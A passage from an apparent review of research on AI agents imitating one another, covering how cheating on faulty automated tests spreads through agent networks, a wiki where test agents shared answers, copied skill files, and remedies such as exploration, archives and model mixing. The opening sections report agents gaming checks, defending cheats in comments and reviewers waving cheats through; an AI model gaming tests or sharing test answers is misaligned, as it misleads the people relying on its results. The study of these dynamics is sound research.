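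Copying from the planted cheater can't explain all of the 11%. The reported sample sizes imply that the 11% is about 84 agents in four networks, where only about 24 agents could have had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Many of the others may have cheated because they saw honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while almost none cheated when the record was empty.

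On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which shows that a planted cheat may not spread at all. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so this doesn't show that agents gave up cheating when they moved on. These rule-abiding agents probably also count towards the 2% figure above. If so, comparing it with 44% exaggerates the influence of a cheating neighbour.

Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages saying that the test was faulty, cheating on the first problem was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, one warning in the chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84, whereas an endorsement from the cheater had no effect. When the record of six teammates included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

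However, the timing of a warning matters. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it. An honest agent's note in the record, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect on how often agents used an accepted cheat.

### Does the habit last?

On a single problem, cheating could sustain itself, since each round's accepted cheats make up the next round's record and seeing one is enough to persuade most agents to cheat. Whether that amounts to lock-in depends on what agents do without the record. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

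But these agents solved both problems in one conversation, so the earlier cheat was still in the text they were working from. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, again compared with 32%. With 168 agents per condition, the difference could easily be chance, though a modest carry-over is also possible.

The habit therefore seems to last about as long as agents can see where it came from. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports something similar for single agents that played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Three models found a way to cheat, often after several games, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. A team could break such a habit by starting new agents without the old record. This may not be possible if the cheat has entered a permanent shared memory or the training data for later models, and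 Vaid leaves open what would happen then.

### When honest work can pass too

Not every model copied. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule throughout Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's models in general.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ordering. They trained small open-weight models until they regularly cheated an automated check, then gave ten of their passing submissions to other agents as examples for new tasks. With examples from one of these models, cheats made up 85% of the submissions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 17% of those from the newer Claude Opus 5, but under 1% of those from GPT-5.5. However, when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed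 and it could try again, it cheated in about a quarter of cases. These rankings aren't directly comparable with Vaid's, because Hu and colleagues used different models and, unlike Vaid, didn't tell the copying agents that cheating was forbidden.

The studies also differ in whether honest work can succeed. In Vaid's main set-up, honest work never passed, so every accepted entry was a cheat. Hu and colleagues used tasks that agents could often solve properly, so correct solutions competed with cheats for space among the examples.

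Suppose a small share x of passing submissions are cheats, and each agent reads k of them before writing its own. It sees a cheat with a probability of about kx. If it then cheats successfully with probability θ, new cheats make up about kxθ of all attempts. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the next share of cheats is about kxθ/u, so in each step the share is multiplied by

R = kθ/u.

When cheating is rare, it spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.05, the share of cheats halves at each step if half of attempts pass honestly, but grows to 2.5 times its size if a tenth do.

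Hu and colleagues estimated R for chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing work. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.4 (95% range 1.4 to 6.3) if the copied code contained comments defending the cheat, and below 1 if it didn't. The comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain, so the agents also made the cheat easier to pass on. When the researchers added enough correct solutions to the pool, the cheating died out.

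Review also lowers R, provided rejected work never reaches the next agent. It multiplies R by the reviewer's chance of accepting a cheat divided by its chance of accepting other passing work. To bring an R of 3.4 below 1, a reviewer would have to accept cheats less than 30% as often as other passing work. The AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automated check.

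## What happened when AI agents copied each other outside the laboratory?

In the coding experiments, agents could see from a label which of their teammates' submissions had passed. Outside the laboratory, agents often copy each other without any such guide. The best evidence of what happens then comes from a small public wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on series of timed questions used this wiki to leave each other notes about the questions and their answers. Each agent worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so new agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki.

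The agents did not all end up doing the same thing. Each page tended towards its own way of writing, and fashions in usernames came and went within days.

### What the record contains

The record covers 14,591 edits to 4,579 pages, with about 92% of the edits on one wiki and the rest on three similar ones. For each edit, it includes the username, time, added lines and full text of the resulting page. The wiki had no index, so the main places agents could look were the page they were editing and a feed of the latest edits across the wiki. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore reconstruct what an agent could see each time it wrote, which is rarely possible with records of human groups.

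The data included 3,099 usernames, after leaving out three accounts that seemed to belong to people. Many of these agents weren't taking the test. On the evening of 18 June, for example, 753 usernames only posted links to a government dataset. De Marzo and colleagues therefore kept only the 1,201 usernames that had written at least once on a page about a test task. These made 5,929 edits, almost all between 16 and 22 June. Repeating the analysis with all 3,099 usernames changed the results very little.

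They then tracked which page each newcomer chose to write on, what it called itself and how it worded its notes. In all three choices, agents copied roughly in proportion to what they could see.

### Choosing a page

The first edit on a task page started a new page for 403 of the 1,201 usernames and added to an existing one for the other 798. When agents added to a page they hadn't written on before, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. They were more likely to choose a page if it made up a larger share of those 100 lines, with a slope of 0.87. A slope of 1 would mean exactly proportional copying.

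Agents responded mainly to how visible a page was at that moment, and less to how many authors it had. Pages with many recent edits have usually had many authors too, but the two effects can be separated because the feed shows only recent edits, so a page that was once busy soon drops out of it. Among pages with 3 to 11 authors so far, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten lines in the feed as one with a single line. Among pages with 3 to 8 lines in the feed, the chance of being chosen roughly doubled once a page had a few authors, but then stayed flat up to 50 authors.

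Visibility alone can concentrate agents on a few pages, because every edit puts its page back at the top of the feed. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who started a new page 26% of the time, which was the rate in the record, and otherwise picked one of the last 100 feed lines at random. The simulation came close to the real distribution, though it produced slightly too few busy pages:

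| Usernames that wrote on the page | Share of pages in the simulation | Share of pages in the record |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The simulated agents ignore what a page is about, but the real agents had reason to look for pages about their tasks, and many received the same task at about the same time. If a fifth of the arriving agents are working on one task, its page will probably get about a fifth of recent edits and about a fifth of the next agents, even if each agent only looks for its own task. So the proportional pattern in page choice is only weak evidence that agents followed each other.

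### Choosing a name

Agents in the test had no instructions about what to call themselves, and they built usernames from capitalised pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The 1,201 usernames contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones, and "Open" and "AI" each appear in about a third of the names. Copies of one model might have favoured those two pieces without any contact, but the agents' choices also varied with the usernames they could see. If a fifth of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about a fifth of the next ones did too.

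Recent names mattered most. When a piece of a username was 10 percentage points more common among the last 30 usernames, newcomers were 8.3 points more likely to use it. The same difference among the 30 names before those added 1.9 points. The page where a newcomer first wrote had more influence than the feed. A 10-point difference among that page's authors added 6.4 points, compared with 3.7 for the feed.

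In the second model, neutral drift with innovation, each simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 usernames with probability 0.93 and invents it with probability 0.07. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the record. Its most common piece appears 477 times, compared with 432 in the record.

The first of these matches is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Only inventions add new pieces, so 1,201 names with three pieces each and a 7% innovation rate must give about 252 new pieces. De Marzo and colleagues also chose the 7% rate because it brought both numbers close to the record. The same rate also reproduces how common the other pieces were, which is better evidence for the model.

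In this model, a piece that drops out of the last 30 names never returns, because newcomers can't copy it and every invention is new. The popular pieces therefore keep changing, as they did on the wiki, where about two of the five most common pieces changed from one day to the next. On 17 June many agents used "Watcher". A day later "Feb" was popular, and by 20 June "Scout" and "OECD" were. De Marzo and colleagues see nothing special about the popular pieces except that somebody used them first. However, some test questions came from the OECD, an international economic organisation, so a batch of OECD tasks may partly explain why "OECD" became popular.

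### Choosing words

Wording is harder to attribute to the agents' tasks, since a question about trade statistics gives no reason to write "1234" instead of "1,234". De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 pairs of competing forms. Two consisted of terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. Seven were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", and eight reflected habits of typing or phrasing, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed".

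The more a form dominated a page, the more likely agents were to use it in their first note that required a choice. The slope was 0.94 for coined terms, 0.86 for habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms. In 348 cases, most uses on the page favoured one form while most of the last 30 uses across the wiki favoured the other, and agents followed the page in 72% of these cases. So, as with names, the page had the most influence, followed by the recent feed and then anything older.

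De Marzo and colleagues summarise the choice between forms A and B in one rule:

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ,

where ρ is A's share of the uses on the page, or of the last 30 uses across the wiki if the page has neither form. The number μ_A is a floor, the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. If both floors were zero, this would be exactly proportional copying.

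De Marzo and colleagues interpret the floors as the model's own habits, since an agent sometimes writes what it would have written whatever the page showed. Agents that saw only "confirmed" on the page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The two floors add up to an average of 0.28 for habits, 0.23 for near-synonyms and only 0.09 for coined terms, which a model is unlikely to produce without having seen them. When a page showed only "#4", agents still wrote "R4" in 5% of cases, perhaps because some had seen it elsewhere on the wiki.

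The floors work like innovation, because they let a form return to a page that has lost it. They also pull each page towards a balance point, μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), where P(A) equals ρ. The pull is slow, because ρ counts all earlier uses on the page. If the first ten uses on a page lean heavily towards one form, the rule implies that by 100 uses the page will on average have lost about half of that lean if the form is a habit, but less than a fifth if it is a coined term. Most pages were active for only about an hour, so they probably kept much of their early lean.

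### Consistent pages on a varied wiki

The third model combines the first model's way of choosing pages with the wording rule. De Marzo and colleagues say each of their models has one free parameter, but this one has two floors for every pair of forms. The model predicted that two uses would be 15 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page than if they were on different pages. In the record, the difference was 19 points.

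Such a gap means that most pages favoured one form but didn't use it exclusively. If two uses from different pages matched half the time, two from the same page would match 69% of the time, as they would on a page where one form made up 81% of uses and another made up 19%. Part of this consistency may also come from agents repeating themselves, since each username made about five edits. When an agent's earlier wording for a coined term or habit conflicted with the page, the agent kept its own form about half the time. The simulated agents don't remember their own wording, which could be why the model's gap is smaller.

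The differences between pages are good evidence of copying, since the model's preferences alone would have favoured the same forms everywhere. Each new page started with whatever the feed showed at the time and then influenced its own later writers. Copying made each page more uniform internally while keeping the pages different from one another.

So the wiki as a whole was not a monoculture, at least for these 17 pairs. But they came from a list of 32, and a pair qualified only if its rarer form made up at least 5% of uses. That rule would have excluded any convention followed almost everywhere on the wiki.

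The wiki wasn't locked in either, since the popular name pieces changed within days and the floors let lost forms return. But most of the activity lasted only a week, too short to show how long a convention could have survived. All the options were also about equally good, except perhaps the pages. The analysis doesn't cover the methods agents used to find answers, where losing a good strategy would have mattered more.

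### Usernames, reading and steering

Usernames don't match agents exactly, because an agent could rename itself and several agents sometimes used the same generic name. Renaming could have strengthened as well as weakened the copying that De Marzo and colleagues measured, although they argue that it can only have weakened it. An agent that returned to its page under a new name would count as a newcomer copying somebody else, when it was continuing its own work.

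The record also doesn't include what agents read. The page in front of an agent predicted the agent's wording better than the feed did, but the agent may not have read either. Since there were no comparable agents without access to the wiki, nobody can measure how much similarity there would have been without copying.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that such a population is easy to steer, because whoever writes first on a page sets the pattern for later agents. This follows from their rule, but they only observed the wiki and didn't plant anything. Vaid did plant a cheater in networks of coding agents, and cheating spread on one problem but not on the other. Coined terms are probably easier to plant than cheats, because they don't conflict with the agents' instructions or habits.

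### Other places where agents meet

The wiki episode is by far the most substantial public record of agents copying each other. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since looked for similar activity elsewhere and traced likely agent posts to at least 14 websites, but most finds consist of a handful of posts and many remain unconfirmed.

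Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that works like Reddit, is much larger. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made by about 185,000 agents from January to October 2026. The 0.5% of posts with at least 100 comments received about 62% of all comments. Ten-hour-old posts received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of one-hour-old posts.

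Both patterns would fit agents that respond to whatever they can see, as on the wiki. But Moltbook's feed can rank posts by votes, which may concentrate attention even if agents don't imitate each other. Spam also contributes, since bots left about half of all the collected comments on just 0.8% of posts. People also write the agents' initial instructions and can intervene later, and the site can't verify which accounts act on their own.

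More importantly, agents can comment on a post without adopting what it recommends. Upvotes might be a better sign of approval, but a post with twice as many comments had only about 1.7 times as many upvotes, whereas on human Reddit the two grow at about the same rate. The study doesn't track whether agents took up each other's methods, so it can't show whether their strategies became more or less diverse.

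### Copied skills

Skill files are better evidence on this point, because a skill is a strategy that an agent can use. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of public skill files are exact copies, but the same collection contains 1.88 million different texts, so the share of copies does not by itself show a monoculture. Duplicates also have several causes. *SkillCenter* (2026) found popular skills that dozens of collections had each stored again, and identical placeholder files that software tools had generated automatically.

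Other studies measured duplication differently. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) found that 46.3% of 40,285 skills on a marketplace shared their name with another listing, but two authors can easily choose the same name independently. Using their similarity detector, Zhu and colleagues found that 66.8% of skills closely resembled at least one other, although only 14.6% were redundant exact copies. They caution that similar skills may have developed separately. Models write some skills, so part of the resemblance could come from different skills being written by the same model.

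Their estimate of 56,043 distinct skills also depends on how the detector groups files. It puts two skills in the same group if a chain of similar files connects them, even if the two have little in common. One group contains 61,651 skills, 45% of all those they analysed, and surely covers more than one procedure. The true number may therefore be considerably higher.

To find out who copied from whom, *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated edit histories of skills on GitHub to trace 2.2 million cases in which a repository (the folder that holds a project's files) acquired a skill. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies. But 64.2% of repositories shared no skill with any other. The rest formed communities around particular topics. As with wording on the wiki, skills therefore varied more across the whole population than within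 its parts.

Developers mostly copied whole collections of skills rather than single ones, and a few repositories supplied almost all the copies. Among sources of the same age with the same number of skills and stars, one with twice as many past copies had roughly three times the odds of having a collection copied. The odds would only have doubled under proportional copying. For single skills, popularity had a weaker effect than it would under proportional copying.

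Seddik's method probably overstates this concentration. When several repositories could have been the source, it attributes the copy to the one that already held the most of the copied skills, which is usually a large catalogue. In 1,534 cases where an installation program had recorded the true source, the method identified it only 26.7% of the time. The dates were much more reliable, falling within a week of the recorded date in 94.6% of cases.

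Copying also left many versions in circulation. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source, so older versions remained in use or at least in storage. Zhu and colleagues looked at groups of three or more skills with the same name and found that 67% of the skills had a more complete version elsewhere in their group, so the most complete version had not displaced the others. "More complete" here roughly means longer and with more code, which doesn't guarantee better results.

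None of these studies records which skills agents load or how well those skills work. Ling and colleagues come closest with installation counts, which averaged 1,268 for web-search skills and between 42 and 266 for every other category. These averages show that demand differs between kinds of skill, but not whether most agents doing the same task use the same one. The public data can't rule out that a few skills dominate actual use, even though millions exist.

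### Trading

Financial markets are a natural place to look for harmful copying, because a profitable trade usually becomes less profitable as more traders make it. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails*, a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI led to monoculture in the cryptocurrency market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses ChatGPT outages to study herding among small investors in stock markets.

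This research is about people who consult AI models. Consulting the same model can make them trade alike even if they never see each other's trades. More varied trading during an outage therefore suggests that the shared model was making people act alike, but not that they were copying one another. To detect copying, researchers would need to know which trades each trader could see before trading, as De Marzo and colleagues did for edits on the wiki. No published field study seems to have done this for AI trading agents.

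## What keeps unused strategies within reach?

On the wiki, wording that had disappeared from a page could return because agents sometimes wrote from habit instead of copying. A population that only imitates needs another way to recover lost strategies. Ackermann and colleagues suggest adding "virtual agents" that keep every strategy visible, or letting agents sample strategies directly. Developers of AI agents do something similar when they keep archives of abandoned versions. They also try to prevent convergence by limiting contact between agents, mixing models or rewarding rare choices.

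### Virtual agents

A virtual agent stays on one strategy permanently. It adds no load, but real agents can sample it like any other agent. Suppose all ten real agents are on link A, each with a latency of 10, and link B is empty. With a virtual agent on each link, there are 12 agents to sample, so each real agent has a 1 in 12 chance per round of sampling the one on B and finding that its own latency there would be only 4. Link B can still lose its last real user, but a real agent will eventually return to it.

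Virtual agents make overshooting more likely. Newcomers arrive in proportion to the users they can see, so a link with one real user and one virtual agent attracts about twice as many newcomers as it would without the virtual agent. Agents therefore have to switch more cautiously, which in the Imitation Protocol means a higher elasticity d.

Ackermann and colleagues' results on speed carry over only if the number of real agents is at least proportional to the number of strategies. On the 20-stage route with its million paths, ten real agents would share the network with a million virtual ones. Each real agent would sample another only about once in 100,000 rounds, so copying would practically stop. Somebody would also have to list every strategy beforehand, which is easy for two links but not feasible for written procedures.

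### The Exploration Protocol

Under the Exploration Protocol, each agent picks a path at random from the full list, with equal chances, and works out what its latency would be there. If that is any lower than its current latency, it switches with probability

min{1, λ × Kℓ_min/(βn) × (ℓ_P − ℓ_Q⁺)/ℓ_P}.

The last fraction is the relative gain, as in the Imitation Protocol. K is the number of paths and n is the number of agents. β is an upper bound on how much one more user can add to a resource's latency, and ℓ_min is the lowest latency of any resource with a single user.

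The Imitation Protocol's damping factor of 1/d is far too weak here, so Kℓ_min/(βn) replaces it. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 drivers used a highway that slowed sharply with traffic, and dividing by the elasticity kept the expected newcomers to about three. If drivers sampled roads directly, half of the other 9,900 would look at the highway in the same round. With the same switching probability, about 164 would move there, and the trip would take more than eight hours.

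On average, n/K agents sample each path, and each one that moves there adds at most β to its latency. The damping factor limits the expected increase to a small fraction of ℓ_min, so even the fastest empty resource doesn't become crowded in one round. This limit can be extremely cautious. For the highway, the factor is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ because β has to allow for all 10,000 drivers being on it, so in practice nobody would switch. A usable rule would have to allow a higher risk of crowding than the proof does.

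Ackermann and colleagues' Theorem 15 states that, from any starting state, agents using this protocol reach a Nash equilibrium in an expected

O(Φ · β · n · ℓ_max/(ℓ_min · κ²))

rounds. Here Φ is the starting potential, ℓ_max the highest latency any path can have, and κ the smallest gain that a switch can ever bring. In any state that isn't an equilibrium, at least one agent could gain κ or more. It samples the right path with probability 1/K and then switches with probability at least λKℓ_min/(βn) × κ/ℓ_max. Multiplying these by the gain κ gives the minimum average progress per round, up to a factor of one half, and K cancels.

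The cancellation can't hold for very large K, though, because the proof leaves out the cap that keeps the switching probability at or below 1. If a single agent has a million links to choose from and only one is better than its own, it needs about a million rounds on average just to sample that link, but the formula's result doesn't grow with the number of links. So the theorem is sound only when there are few enough strategies for the cap not to matter, and exploring at random is a slow way to find one good procedure among millions.

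### Mixing exploration with imitation

Ackermann and colleagues prefer a combination of the two protocols, in which each agent explores with probability one half in each round and otherwise imitates. Both rules lower the potential on average, so they don't undo each other's progress. Imitation still makes about half its usual progress per round, so the population reaches an approximate equilibrium as fast as under pure imitation, up to a factor of two. But the population can no longer get stuck where only an unused path would be better, because exploring agents will eventually find that path. In the long run, play ends in a Nash equilibrium.

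The table shows these rules applied to the ten agents when they all start on link A, with λ = 1/4 and no threshold. The switching probability is halved in the version with virtual agents.

| Rule | Average rounds until an agent uses B | Average rounds until the 8, 2 equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | Never |
| Imitation with virtual agents | 16 | 64 |
| Exploration only | 27 | 185 |
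| Half imitation, half exploration | 54 | 118 |

The mixture takes longer than pure exploration to find link B, but once one agent uses it, others can copy that agent. The expression in Theorem 15 comes to 88,000 for this game, before its constant, so the theorem is a very loose guide to actual times. Virtual agents do best here because there are only two links.

Exploration also helps when conditions change. In the earlier driving example, 100 drivers abandoned a long road that they needed once 50 more arrived. If some had still been exploring, they would have found it again. However, these guarantees hold only for congestion games. For example, an agent that tries the shared workspace when everyone else works alone earns nothing there, so it has no reason to stay.

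The protocol assumes that agents can work out the latency of a path nobody is using. In practice an agent may have to try the path to find out, and most untried strategies are probably worse than the current one. Ackermann and colleagues note that learning about new strategies can be complex and demanding, and conclude that agents should do it only rarely. But if the ten agents explored in just 1% of rounds, link B would stay empty for about 2,700 rounds. Each agent also does better if the others explore and it copies what they find, a problem Rogers described. A designer can require exploration. Jha and colleagues forced agents to search alone in 15% of rounds, but in their bandit experiment social populations still didn't reliably do better than solo ones.

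### Archives

An archive keeps unused strategies available, much as a set of virtual agents does, but only those that an agent has already tried. It doesn't require a complete list of strategies, and it grows as the search continues.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify programs and an automatic test scores the results. The system stores the programs in a database, mainly to bring earlier ideas back in later generations. When it asks a model for an improvement, it includes several stored programs in the prompt. The database combines two older methods, MAP-Elites and islands, but the paper gives few details. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains how OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, combines them. Each island is a separate subpopulation with its own grid, and each cell in the grid is for one type of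 program, such as programs of a certain complexity. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program.

A short program with a mediocre score can survive alongside a long one with an excellent score because they are in different cells. Once a cell is filled, it stays filled, so no type of program is lost. An individual program can still be lost when a better one replaces it in its cell. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) prevents this loss by also recording every program its agents submit, including those that failed the evaluation.

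Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution, by giving the models the same initial program every time, and it did much worse on both problems they tried. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not whether keeping different kinds of programs does. *CodeEvolve* (2025) comes closer to testing that by comparing MAP-Elites with a simple rule that lets a new program in only if it beats the worst one in a population of limited size. Only the MAP-Elites versions surpassed AlphaEvolve's results.

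The clearest comparison comes from a system that rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent and had it modify its own code, without changing the underlying model. Every new version that could still edit code went into an archive, and any version in the archive could become the parent of the next one. The chance of selection was proportional to

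1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c),

where α is the version's score on a coding benchmark and c is the number of working versions already derived from it. A version that scores 50% and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. An untouched version that scores only 20% gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. No version's chance ever falls to zero, unless it has a perfect score and there is nothing left to improve.

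After 80 rounds of modification, the best agents scored as follows on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always modifying the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, always modifying the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
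| Archive, any version can be chosen | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The gap between having an archive and not having one is large, but it exaggerates the value of keeping old variants. Without the archive, the system had to continue from its latest version even if that was worse than the one before, which a population that copies successful members wouldn't do. The third row is a better comparison because that system could always return to its best version, but never went back to the others. Allowing it to do so added 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always picked the best version probably wouldn't have continued from either.

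These differences are less certain than they look. Eight points on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50, and Zhang and colleagues seem to have run each weaker version only once. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot did give similar scores, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, which helps explain why there weren't more.

The third row also shows that an archive keeps a strategy within reach only if the strategy has a real chance of being selected, which a virtual agent provides. The agents in Jha and colleagues' skill experiment kept their old skill files and were free to use them, yet most of the skills in use still descended from one or two early revisions.

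Later systems have kept the archive and changed how they choose from it. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring each agent together with its descendants, so an agent with a poor score can still look promising if its descendants do well. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite both their own code and the procedure that modifies them, and keeps earlier versions as starting points. In *SelfSearch* (2026), self-improving agents build only on the current version but can read records of previous attempts. Removing the records lowered average success by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, so knowing what has been tried helps somewhat.

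Some evidence also suggests that elaborate archives may be unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built systems with two simple methods on the same budget. One method samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best, and the other generates programs in batches and shows the model some of those that worked. In every setting, at least one of the two did as well as the purpose-built system or better, though taking the better of two methods slightly favours the simple side. Independent attempts don't copy each other, so they can't lose a strategy that way. The paper also found that changing which programs the search could produce at all mattered more than how the search was organised. This points to a general limit of archives, which can only restore strategies that have already been found.

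### Limited contact

Keeping agents apart slows convergence and can keep more than one strategy in use. Suppose 100 agents copy each other at random, half start with one date format and half with another, and they are randomly divided into ten isolated groups of ten. Each group will settle on one format after about a dozen rounds on average. But the chance that all ten groups settle on the same one is only about 1 in 840, so the population as a whole will almost certainly keep both. If the groups later exchange members or ideas, a group can regain a strategy it has lost, but only if another group still has it.

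Whether this improves results depends on the task. Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulation predicted that groups in slow networks would do better on hard problems, but Mason and Watts found the opposite in people. When He and colleagues tested the prediction on language models and search programs, they found no sign that slow networks helped either kind of agent more on harder landscapes. Faster networks gave agents with random starts a small advantage, but it had disappeared by the last round. However, none of the eight networks isolated any agent for long.

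Two experiments with people found benefits from weaker contact. In one of them, *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), the best results came from combining discoveries from separate lines of work. Fully connected groups tended to converge on one line, while partly connected groups kept more variety and produced more complex solutions. On the grid, two mediocre positions can't be combined into a better one, and this difference may explain why slow networks helped in one experiment and not in the other. Skill files are probably more like Derex and Boyd's task, because an agent can merge two procedures.

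*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested groups of three people looking for the shortest route through a set of points. Members of some groups saw each other's solutions constantly, others only now and then, and others never. Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both, apparently because people kept exploring between the times they could copy.

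In the closest test on AI agents, Jha and colleagues compared early copying with spread-out copying. GLM agents did better when they spread out their copying, which fits Bernstein and colleagues' finding, but the effect for the other model was unclear.

Some program-search systems also let islands exchange programs only occasionally. In *AgenticEvolve*, the islands form a ring, and after a certain number of submissions, an island receives some of the best programs from its two neighbours. Its agent then decides whether to use them. The evidence that isolation itself improves results in such systems seems weaker than the evidence for archives.

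### Mixing models

Agents on different models start out less alike than agents on the same model, and in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment they were also much better at giving different answers when they tried to. Mixing models can also break the symmetry that keeps identical learners together, if the models differ by more than the threshold given by Karuturi and colleagues.

This adds variety to what agents try, but it doesn't stop them from copying each other afterwards. Mixing model families didn't reliably broaden the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied. Copying can also eliminate a mixture. In the simulation with 512 users, three models started out equally common, but in large groups playing the collective risk game, users who copied successful setups mostly ended up on one model. To keep a mixture, somebody would have to prevent users from switching or keep bringing the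 other models back.

Evidence that mixing models improves performance is weak. AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model for most suggestions and a stronger model for occasional, better suggestions. It did worse when Novikov and colleagues ran it with only a small model, but losing either the stronger model or the mixture could explain that result. A fair test would compare the mixture with the stronger model alone, using the same amount of computing for each.

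### Rewarding rare choices

In congestion games, crowding protects rare strategies because they earn higher payoffs. A designer can create the same advantage where popularity does no harm. *The Clone Game*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this for security. If an attack works only on agents that choose a certain action, an attacker who can exploit one agent can exploit every other agent that makes the same choice. The paper uses "collision" for the matching chance, the chance that agents make the same choice, and proves that it equals the expected rate at which such attacks carry over from one agent to another.

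The usual measures of good play don't detect the risk of every agent choosing the same action. If all agents benefit from doing so, they can earn the highest possible total and none of them can gain by switching, but a single attack works on all of them.

The proposed remedy, Eco-MD, modifies a standard learning rule called Hedge, which gives each action a weight and raises the weights of actions that have paid well. Eco-MD adds a bonus for actions that are rare in the population, together with an anonymous "private niche" that apparently gives each agent a leaning of its own. Across six matrix games, where a table gives the payoff for each combination of actions, it produced these averages:

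| | Hedge | Eco-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.569 | 0.430 |
| Success rate of attacks | 0.613 | 0.472 |
| Total payoff, relative to Hedge | 100% | 94% |

So agents became more varied and harder to attack, but they earned somewhat less. Rules of this type also never lower an action's weight to zero, so an action can become very rare but never disappear. The paper proves that agents learn nearly as well as under Hedge if the bonus shrinks over time. The protection for rare actions presumably shrinks with it, so a population that needs lasting variety may have to keep accepting lower earnings.

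The agents in these games were simple learning rules rather than language models, and a fixed game offers nothing new to discover. The games therefore show how much variety lowers performance when the best action stays the same. The main benefit of variety is having alternatives ready when conditions change, which a fixed game cannot test. The paper includes one test in a changing environment, where agents were also harder to probe for weaknesses after the change.
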